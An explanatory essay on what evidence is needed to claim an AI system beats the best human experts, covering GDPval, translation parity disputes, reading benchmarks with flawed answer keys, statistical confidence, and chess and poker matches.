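# What evidence should be required before calling a system better than the best human experts

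## What the claim says and what evidence is offered for it

A superhuman claim says that an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs a stated task better than the best human experts, not just typical ones. People made such claims about chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and about Go after DeepMind's AlphaGo. They now make them about medical diagnosis, forecasting, mathematics and office work. The evidence ranges from a single test score to randomised trials that follow patients for years. How much evidence to require depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do, but most such claims omit much of the information needed to check them in the first place.

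On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5.2, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks spanning 44 occupations". The evidence was GDPval, a test OpenAI had built itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a written request and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A model makes its own version from the same request. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the two unlabelled versions and pick the better one or call a tie. GPT‑5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. A later model, GPT‑5.5, reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

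This test is more careful than those behind most claims of superhuman performance. OpenAI's conclusion from it is still incomplete until OpenAI specifies five things: the task, the comparator (the humans a system is measured against, with their number, skill, tools, time and pay), the conditions, the measure, and whether average or worst-case performance counts.

### The five parts of the claim

The qualifier "well-specified" matters a lot in OpenAI's sentence. GDPval puts the whole context into the request, allows one answer, and leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, dropping details such as where in the files to find a number, GPT-5 did worse.

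The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work and required them to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results don't contradict the GDPval score, because GDPval gives models a complete brief, while Epoch's tasks require them to work out the brief first.

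Each GDPval task compares the model's work with one professional's. OpenAI's announcement calls these people "industry professionals" in one place and "top industry professionals" in another. Recruiters asked for strong résumés and a record of promotion, so the group is probably better than is typical for the occupation. But nobody ranked its members against their peers, so no measurement supports calling them "top".

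The conditions are the time, tools and money that each side had. The professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes per task, which comes to $361 at median wages. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast, at under 1% of the cost. The humans had more time, which makes the model's result more impressive. Most benchmark reports don't give readers enough information to tell which side the conditions favored. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, meaning a recorded human score, and only one of those 49 states a time limit for the people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

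The 70.9% figure combines wins and ties. GPT-5.2 clearly won 49.8% of comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. Because ties count for both sides, both can score above half on this measure, and the professionals "beat or tied" GPT-5.2 in 50.2% of comparisons. The model still comes out ahead, since it won far more often than it lost. The verdicts are also not fully reliable, since two expert graders in the original study agreed with each other 71% of the time.

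These figures are all averages. To find out how serious GPT-5's failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate the tasks it had lost. The experts judged about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost roughly 61% of its comparisons, that is about 2% of all tasks. The experts rated only the model's losing work, so there is no human rate to compare this with. GDPval can therefore support a claim about average quality, but not a claim that the system is safer than the professionals.

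### Four comparators, and the best of n experts

"Better than experts" can mean better than a typical expert, better than the best expert tested, better than the best in the world, or better than a team or pooled panel. People often confuse the middle two, and the size of the difference between them is easy to calculate.

Suppose that skill at some task follows a normal distribution among experts, and that a study tests *n* of them at random. The best of them will stand, on average, this many standard deviations above the expert mean:

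$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the share of experts below x. The factor *n* is there because any of the *n* people might be the best. If that person has skill x, the other *n* − 1 must all fall below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula for any rank. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance from worst to best, which is twice E_n because the distribution is symmetric.

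A system whose skill is 1.2 standard deviations above the expert mean outperforms about 88.5% of experts, so the chance that it beats all *n* is 0.885 to the power *n*.

| Experts tested | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that the system beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.51 | about 1 in 200,000 |

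The same AI system would probably beat the best expert in a study with three experts, probably lose in a study with ten, and almost certainly lose in a study with a hundred. Cook's approximation for large samples puts the best of a thousand experts at about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so in a large profession the best expert tested can be far less skilled than the best in the world.

The calculation assumes that experts are recruited at random, which studies don't do. Three world champions are much harder to beat than the figure for *n* = 3 suggests, while three volunteers who happened to be available may be easier. The calculation also assumes that the test measures skill without error. On a short test the top human score is partly luck, which raises the score the system has to beat. Testing the top scorer again would show by how much. The right-hand column does not depend on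 the bell curve, because it needs only the share of experts whom the system outperforms.

A panel of experts is usually harder to beat than a single expert, because pooling cancels individual mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. A system that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than any one of the doctors but less accurate than their majority vote. Real experts tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from pooling is usually smaller. Some writers deliberately require a system to beat groups of experts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that exceeds "large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks, so its definition doesn't need to distinguish between beating individuals and beating groups.

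### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule. It is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it, but the human score, if there is one, usually comes from different people on a different occasion. A superhuman claim is benchmark-only if its sole support is a benchmark score above a recorded human score. In a recent example of such evidence, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments. Kamradt concludes that the model has in effect reached human level on that benchmark, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is superhuman.

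Some scores compare models only with each other, not with humans. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings, which come from wins and losses between pairs of models. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap means the older model should win about 56% of the time when the two are compared, but it doesn't show how either would do against a human expert, such as an accountant.

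In a head-to-head comparison, the system and the experts do the same tasks under stated, comparable conditions. GDPval meets this definition, but it acknowledges that graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In a blind prospective test, no participant can know the answers when the predictions are submitted. Forecasting next year's election is a clear example. This is a stronger kind of blindness than GDPval's, where the graders did not know who had produced each piece of work, but the finished human work already existed.

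Outcome evidence is data on whether the work achieved its purpose, such as cancers missed or money raised, rather than on whether experts agreed with it. A program could agree with radiologists on every scan and still miss the cancers they miss. For GDPval, outcome evidence might be whether the sales presentation won the customer.

Adversarial probing is a search by skilled opponents for inputs on which the system fails. It is the natural evidence for a worst-case claim because random test items seldom expose a rare weakness, while an opponent can search for one. AlphaGo's match victories, for instance, could not establish how a Go program would fare against people looking for its weaknesses.

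### Reference answers, contamination and confidence intervals

The reference answer, which is the answer treated as correct when the system and the humans are scored, is sometimes wrong. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement, a new version of one of its long-document tests corrected wrong answers in about 5% of the tasks. On a test that marks each item simply right or wrong, errors at that rate would mean that a system that answered every item correctly scored only about 95%, and differences between scores above 95% would mostly reflect agreement with the wrong answers. If the reference answer is itself the experts' majority opinion, the majority scores 100% by definition, and a system loses a point whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

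Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so any published test may be included, and the model can then recall an answer that the human experts had to work out. Patwardhan and colleagues published the requests and reference files for 220 GDPval tasks, which helps other researchers but also means that any later model could be trained on them. Even without leakage, developers can train a model towards a test's general style, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. The usual defences are private test sets and questions newer than the training data. Reviewers often can't establish whether a benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch had examined by October 2026, one earned the grade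 "verified", three were "flawed", and there was too little information for the other four.

Even on a clean test, chance affects the result, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score. A 95% confidence interval for a difference is calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For GPT-5.2, counting a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1 gives an average of 0.498 − 0.291 = 0.207, a lead of 20.7 points, and the standard deviation of the individual results is about 0.86. Assuming 220 tasks with one comparison each, the standard error is 0.86/√220, or about 0.058. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 9 to 32 points. This is well above zero, so luck in the choice of tasks does not explain the lead.

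But the claim was about 44 occupations, and the 220 tasks include only five from each. For a single occupation with the same average, the same formula gives a margin of plus or minus 76 points. The formula is only rough for so few tasks, but no formula would give a precise estimate from five. The evidence supports a lead across the whole collection of tasks, but not the claim "better than professionals" for nurses or lawyers alone.

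The opposite error is to count every comparison as an independent result. In the original study, each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. Treating all 1,980 comparisons as independent would give an interval of only about 4 points either side, which is too narrow because the nine verdicts on a task are not independent of one another. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the task as the unit in its definition of superintelligence. It takes the difference between the system's score and the expert team's on each task, divides the average difference by its standard error, and requires a ratio of at least 2, which is about the 95% criterion. Using differences also removes most of the effect of task difficulty, because a hard task lowers both scores.

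### Google DeepMind's grades and the objection from uneven ability

"Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to give "expert" and "superhuman" fixed meanings. It grades a system "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it "outperforms 100% of humans". Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill at all, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. That group is far wider than professional writers, so a system can be graded "Expert" even if most experts in the ordinary sense outperform it.

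Percentiles are at least definite, so we can calculate how little a small study establishes. A system at the 90th percentile beats three randomly chosen skilled adults 73% of the time, one at the 99th percentile does so 97% of the time, and even a median system does so one time in eight. A study with three opponents therefore cannot distinguish the grades. The top grade cannot be tested directly, because nobody can compare a system with every human. Researchers have to infer it, either from a win over a champion whose rank is secure or from a task on which no human comes close to the system. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue and AlphaGo at "Exceptional", and the protein-structure program AlphaFold at "Superhuman".

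They also apply their own comparator inconsistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, though most people are not skilled at drawing. They leave open whether the humans should have tools. In their example of a self-driving car, the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver. The paper supplies no benchmark, but a successor from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a basis for measurement.

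Some researchers think the vocabulary itself is a mistake. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls "human-level" generality "ill-defined" and says there is no reason why the most capable machines should have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or why human performance should be the natural reference point. On this view, "superhuman" is underspecified because abilities are too uneven for one word to describe.

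The objection seems right against a bare statement that some model "is superhuman", but it has much less force against a claim that names its task and comparator. Chess programs are superhuman at chess even though they are useless at cooking. Morris and colleagues also accept that models' abilities are uneven, and recommend that developers document each model's mixture of levels.

Even when the task is named, a system's performance within it can be uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and a check found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model detected neither problem until Mollick pointed it out. Course design could be treated as one task, on which the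 system is expert with lapses, or as two tasks, scholarship and taste, on which it performs at different levels. Whether a superhuman claim about "designing a course" could be true depends on that choice, which no measurement settles. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* reports coverage, the share of task families in which the system beats the expert team by the required margin. This quantifies the unevenness, though someone still has to choose the families.

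## Translation and reading tests: claims that rest on a benchmark

### Microsoft's parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). They claimed only parity, which is weaker than a superhuman claim, and tested it more carefully than was usual. The claim still failed within months, once other researchers changed the test.

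The 2,001 Chinese news sentences came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. WMT's own English version contained errors, so Microsoft bought a new one from a vendor, whose translators were told not to use online translation engines. Bilingual crowd workers then saw one sentence at a time with one English version, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. They rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and the vendor's translation 68.5. Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, and the system met that definition.

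Under this definition, a noisier test makes parity easier to reach, because it is more likely to miss a real difference. A stricter definition would fix in advance the largest gap that counts as negligible, and require evidence that the true gap is smaller. Microsoft's headline scores came from a single sample of sentences, rated three times by largely the same workers. On three other samples, the vendor's translation scored 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points higher than the same system's. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, so each counted as parity.

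The choice of human translation mattered even more. WMT's original English translation averaged 62.1, well below the system's score. Because people had produced this poor translation too, Microsoft could truthfully have said that its system beat a human translation.

### What changed when others repeated the test

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, which let two groups repeat the comparison. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, changed the raters and how much text they saw. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience, who compared the human and machine versions and picked the better one or called a tie. When these raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine version 103 times and the human version 86 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So using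 professional raters did not by itself overturn Microsoft's result. When they judged the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred the human version 104 times to 74, a statistically significant difference. Other raters, who judged only the quality of the English, preferred the human version whether they saw single sentences or whole articles.

The system translated each sentence separately, and some of its mistakes are visible only when the sentences are read together. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object.

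*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified a different problem. About half of the Chinese sentences had started out as English and been translated into Chinese by WMT's organisers, so on that half the system was translating a translation back into its original language. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the vocabulary of the half first written in Chinese was 13% more varied. Toral and colleagues had five bilingual raters rank the versions again. The human translation was significantly ahead on text first written in Chinese, while the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead on text first written in English. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the Chinese originals, the human translation was again significantly better. This is probably the most damaging result, since it needed no new raters or rating method.

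The raters' expertise also mattered. Two of the five were professional translators and three were language-technology researchers. Both groups ranked the human translation first for texts originally written in Chinese, but the gap between human and machine was nearly three times as wide for the professionals, and only their gap was significant. Their skill may have made a difference because they saw the sentences in order, with their neighbours, whereas raters in the other study saw single sentences. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from a reference version and to favour literal machine ones.

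The two groups then combined their work in Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. One researcher marked errors in translations of 150 sentences without knowing who had produced them. The machine's translations contained at least one error in 118 sentences, and those by Microsoft's vendor did in 81. Microsoft's own check had found incorrect words in 7.6% of the system's sentences, but this one found them in 57%. Error counts evidently depend a great deal on who does the checking, so they are informative only when the same person checks both the human and machine translations.

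The joint study also used a second professional translation, which the vendor had edited heavily to make the English fluent. It had errors in 103 sentences, not significantly fewer than the machine translation. Raters who judged the accuracy of whole articles preferred it to the machine translation by 50% to 41%, also not a significant difference. If Microsoft had hired this vendor, its parity claim would have held up better.

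These re-evaluations used few raters, one language pair and only news, but a larger test supports them. At WMT 2018, an English-to-Czech system scored significantly above the human translation. In 2019, WMT began using only source texts that were not themselves translations, and showing raters the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that the same system then scored significantly below the human translation, although the test texts had also changed.

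### Human translations at WMT since 2022

Machine translation has improved a lot since then. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT campaigns of 2022 to 2024 in which annotators marked individual errors in both human and machine translations. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the human translation came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. These campaigns came after the reforms of 2019, so the main objections to Microsoft's test are much weaker when applied to them.

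Systems are still compared with only one or two commissioned translations per language pair, and annotators found errors in anywhere from 19% to 87% of the segments in these translations, depending on the pair. For Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's claim, the 2023 human translation ranked 12th of 16 and had errors in 87% of its segments, so its low rank may be due more to its own poor quality than to the strength of the machines. Poor human translation is a less likely explanation for the English-to-Spanish result, because only 19% of that translation's segments had errors and seven entries still beat it. WMT's results support the claim that the best systems now outperform the translations it commissions in those pairs, but they don't show that the systems outperform the best translators. Showing that would require several translators of established standing, with enough time and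 pay, and a separate score for each.

The organisers' 2025 report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". WMT has largely dropped the comparison with people for 2026. It announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected (WMT, 2026). Of the references selected in *In the Blind* (2026), 55% came from open models, 44% from closed models and 1% from human correction. WMT also planned to have people compare the systems directly with one another. That should rank the systems well, but without an independent human translation it cannot support or refute a claim that a system is superhuman.

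### The human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

A computer usually marks reading tests. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of the text. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE are collections of English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All three have public leaderboards that include a human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the human entry ranked 30th on the second version of SQuAD, 23rd on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE. Many researchers had taken such rankings as proof of superhuman ability.

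The humans in these comparisons were mostly crowd workers. For the first version of SQuAD, at least three workers answered each question. The human score came from marking one worker's answer against the others', so a disagreement between workers could count as a human error. Workers were told to answer five questions in two minutes and earned $9 an hour. The second version 2.0 used a majority vote of the workers' answers, suggested a minute per question and paid $10.50 an hour. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 on the second.

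On most SuperGLUE tasks, humans answered only a small part of the test. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0% on 100 items, while the best system scored 92.4% on all 3,245. The standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the system's lead of 3.4 points is within the 95% margin of about 6 points either way.

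Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on six others. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay made people careless, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The human score was based on a majority vote of several workers on most tasks but was an average of individual scores on one, so "human performance" meant a small panel in some columns of the leaderboard and a single person in another.

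The systems also had help that the humans lacked. In several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote the items had habits such as using negative words to create contradictions. On a set of web questions, one model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in its training data. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that the language models of the time were superhuman or that humans were still better.

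### How wrong reference answers distort a comparison

Some of the reference answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, but the reference answer is yes. In another SuperGLUE task, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Tedeschi and colleagues gave 25 people at a language-technology conference six items on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the reference answer on three of the six.

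If 5% of the reference answers on a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 95%, but a system that has learned to make the same errors as the answer key can score higher. Let *e* be the share of wrong reference answers, *a* the system's accuracy on the sound items, and *b* the share of wrong reference answers that it reproduces. Its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

If *a* is 98% and *b* is 60%, the score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 96.1%. The system's true accuracy is lower, because each wrong answer it reproduces is a mistake. The table also includes an expert who is right 97% of the time on every kind of item.

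| Who takes the test | True accuracy | Score against the flawed key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100% | 95.0% |
| Expert | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| System that has learned some of the errors | 95.1% | 96.1% |

The least accurate of the three gets the highest score. With these figures, the system scores higher than the perfect solver if it reproduces more than 38% of the wrong answers.

A system can learn such errors through contamination, or because the same kind of annotator, with the same habits, wrote both the training items and the test. An earlier study of GLUE, which Tedeschi and colleagues describe, suggests that this happened. When the study counted only items on which five people agreed unanimously, humans gained more than 3 points on the systems on average. Part of that gain was inevitable, because selecting items that people agree on raises human scores. But on some tasks the systems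 scored lower on these clearer items than on the full test, which is hard to explain unless they had learned quirks of the answer key.

Newer tests have the same problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, have errors in their reference answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 93.5%, and leading models already score above 90%. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with other names and then ranked nine translation systems with automatic metrics. The order changed in up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

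### From benchmark scores to "top performer"

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added people to a closely related version of this scale by treating each group of humans as if it were a model. Domain experts scored 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and "top performers" 4.53. The strongest model in the data, GPT-5, scored 2.81. The post extended the leading models' trend in a straight line and forecast that AI would reach the top-performer level around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

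That level rests on two scores, both 90%. One is a top player's score on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The other is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's score on a mathematics test called MATH. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's source list, the medallist's score covers all difficulty levels, but the analysis uses it for the hardest level alone. Two people's scores on unrelated tests cannot establish the top of human ability, and the forecast's interval does not include uncertainty about where that top is.

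The scores for the lower levels are not much more reliable. Two groups of PhD-level experts scored 81.2% and 69.7% on the same set of science questions, GPQA Diamond. The experts' score on MMLU is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test. The committee level uses a collective score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 79.6% for a finance test, though that figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The analysis also leaves out eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that are easy for people and hard for machines. When those are included, average humans rank above domain experts, which suggests that a single scale cannot rank both people and models.

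A commenter on the post objected that its claims must be false, since average people, generalists and experts can all still find work. The commenter added that the post's labels obscure the real finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The authors replied that real experts took these tests, with limited time, and did worse than leading models. That supports only the narrow claim that leading models answer more of certain closed questions correctly than the PhD-level people who tried them. It does not support the forecast about top performers. The commenter is right to object to the labels, because "domain expert" is a misleading name for a score on a set of exam questions.

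### What benchmarks are good for

Outsiders can quickly expose a false claim that rests on a benchmark because benchmarks are cheap to repeat. They refuted Microsoft's claim within months because the test sentences were public and Microsoft had published its output. Läubli and colleagues paid nine translators an average of $188.75 each, about $1,700 total, to show that the result depended on judging sentences one at a time. If Microsoft had tested its system only on private documents for its own customers, nobody outside the company could have checked the claim this way.

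A high score is also some evidence when the questions are sound and the lead is large. When GPQA appeared in late 2023, PhD-level experts scored 65% on the full set and the best model scored 39%. Leading models passed the experts within about a year. Margondai and colleagues note that an independent audit of the Diamond subset found most of its questions valid. They also argue that once AI passes an expert score of this kind, experts do not regain the lead.

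Benchmarks provide stronger evidence against a claim of ability than for one, because there are many ways to get a high score without the ability but far fewer ways to have it and fail an easy test. The language model BERT once scored close to humans on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Tedeschi and colleagues recount that when researchers wrote items on which BERT's shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to chance or below. This refuted the claim that BERT could draw such inferences as people do, without a trial with human experts. A failure counts only if the reference answers are right and the testers gave the system clear instructions and the tools it would normally have.

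## Chess and poker: how many games a match needs

A match avoids two of the problems with benchmarks. The rules determine who won, so there is no answer key that could be wrong, and a program cannot look up the result of a game that nobody has played yet. The usual weakness of a match is too few games.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. Kasparov was a nearly ideal opponent for the comparison, since he was the world's strongest player and had $300,000 more to gain by winning than by losing. Doubts about whether the match showed Deep Blue was better concern the number of games and the conditions.

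If Deep Blue and Kasparov were equally strong, each decisive game was a coin toss. Deep Blue then had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three, because one side or the other had to. The chance of exactly two wins and a loss was 38%. A much stronger machine, one that won 75% of its decisive games, would finish with that score 42% of the time, so the score barely helps to distinguish a much stronger machine from an equal one.

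One misjudged position decided the match. Kasparov resigned the second game, although later analysis showed he could still have drawn it. A draw would have tied the match at 3–3.

The conditions also favoured IBM. Its team could change the program between games and prepare from Kasparov's whole career. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, but he had no games by the upgraded machine to study. IBM then declined a rematch, so nobody could find out whether the result would repeat. The match showed that a machine could beat the world champion over six games, but not that it was the better player.

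A longer match would have reduced the uncertainty, but only slowly. If half the games between equal players are draws, the standard deviation of a single game's result is about 0.35 points. The standard error of the average over *n* games is 0.35/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many games. For six games, the 95% margin is about 28 percentage points either way. Deep Blue scored 58%, which is 8 percentage points above an even result, and a match would need about 70 games to reduce the margin to that size.

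### How later results settled the question in chess

Three matches between top players and commercially available programs in 2002 and 2003 were tied. In 2005 the purpose-built machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½, with five wins and a draw. If the two were equally strong, Hydra would win all five decisive games only once in 32 times. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, with two wins and four draws.

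The Kramnik score alone is weak evidence. A program equal to Kramnik in strength would win both decisive games one time in four, and he lost one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move. But the conditions addressed the main objections to the 1997 match. Kramnik received a copy of the program weeks beforehand, and the rules barred its developers from changing it during the match, apart from limited updates to its stored openings.

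Since then the evidence has come mainly from ratings, which pool thousands of games. The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts the average score of player A against player B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If a chess program, or engine, is rated 3,600 and a grandmaster is rated 2,800, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so the engine's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.990. The grandmaster should score about one point in a hundred games. By the same formula, Deep Blue's 58% score against Kasparov implies a lead of 58 rating points, with a margin of error from roughly 150 points weaker than Kasparov to 320 points stronger.

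The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Comparing engines with people requires games between engines and rated humans, but top players have played few serious games on equal terms against engines since 2006. A modern engine's rating therefore depends on a chain in which old engines beat people, newer engines beat the old ones, and so on. Each step assumes that an advantage over another engine carries over to humans. This makes the exact figure doubtful, but a lead of several hundred points is too large for this kind of error to explain.

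Odds games, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, are a newer way to compare engines with humans. In even games, a grandmaster would score too little for the results to distinguish an 800-point rating lead from a 1,000-point one. A handicap brings the score closer to 50%, where a few dozen games are informative. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat the engine Komodo 5–1. More recently, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained for such games has given up a knight and still won most of its fast games against grandmasters. An extra knight would normally decide a game between two grandmasters. Short time limits help the engine, so these results are weaker evidence about slow chess.

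### Luck in poker

Poker needs far longer matches, because the cards largely decide any single hand. Most of the research has used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones, and can bet anything up to all their chips. Results are usually measured in big blinds, a big blind being a forced bet that one player makes before seeing any action. Professionals consider an advantage of 9 big blinds per 100 hands huge, according to Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*. In a million hands between two programs, they measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds for a single hand. That variation, due to luck, is more than 140 times the 0.09 big blinds per hand that a player with a huge advantage wins on average.

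The square-root rule gives the number of hands at which the 95% margin shrinks to the size of the advantage:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation per hand and *d* is the true advantage per hand. With σ at 13 big blinds and an advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands (*d* = 0.10), a match needs about 65,000 hands. With an advantage of 5, it needs about 260,000. Even at these lengths, a match would give a significant result only about half the time, because the measured lead falls below the true advantage as often as above it.

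Three programs from Carnegie Mellon University have played well-documented matches against professionals.

| Match | Professionals | Hands | Program's result (big blinds per 100 hands) | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, two-player, 2015 | 4 | 80,000 | −9.2 | At the 90% level, not 95% |
| Libratus, two-player, 2017 | 4 | 120,000 | +14.7 | p = 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals, 2019 | 13 in rotation | 10,000 | +4.8 after correction for luck | p = 0.028, one-sided |
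| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 2 in separate games | 10,000 | +3.3 after correction for luck | p = 0.014, one-sided |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the program had no real advantage.

### Claudico and duplicate deals

Claudico's four opponents were all ranked in the world's top ten at this form of poker, and they split a $100,000 prize pool according to their results. Ganzfried, who helped build the program, describes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) how the organisers removed some of the luck. They paired the professionals and put the members of each pair in different rooms. Whatever cards one of them held against Claudico, Claudico held against the other. Suppose the first player wins $5,000 with aces against Claudico's kings, and Claudico wins $10,000 with aces against the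 second player's kings. Claudico then got more out of the same cards than the first player did.

Duplicate deals cancel the luck of the cards but not the luck in how players happen to act on them. The individual totals in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) imply that one pair of professionals beat Claudico by 15.0 big blinds per 100 hands and the other by 3.3, with each pair playing 40,000 hands. Some of that gap may be skill, but much of it is probably luck.

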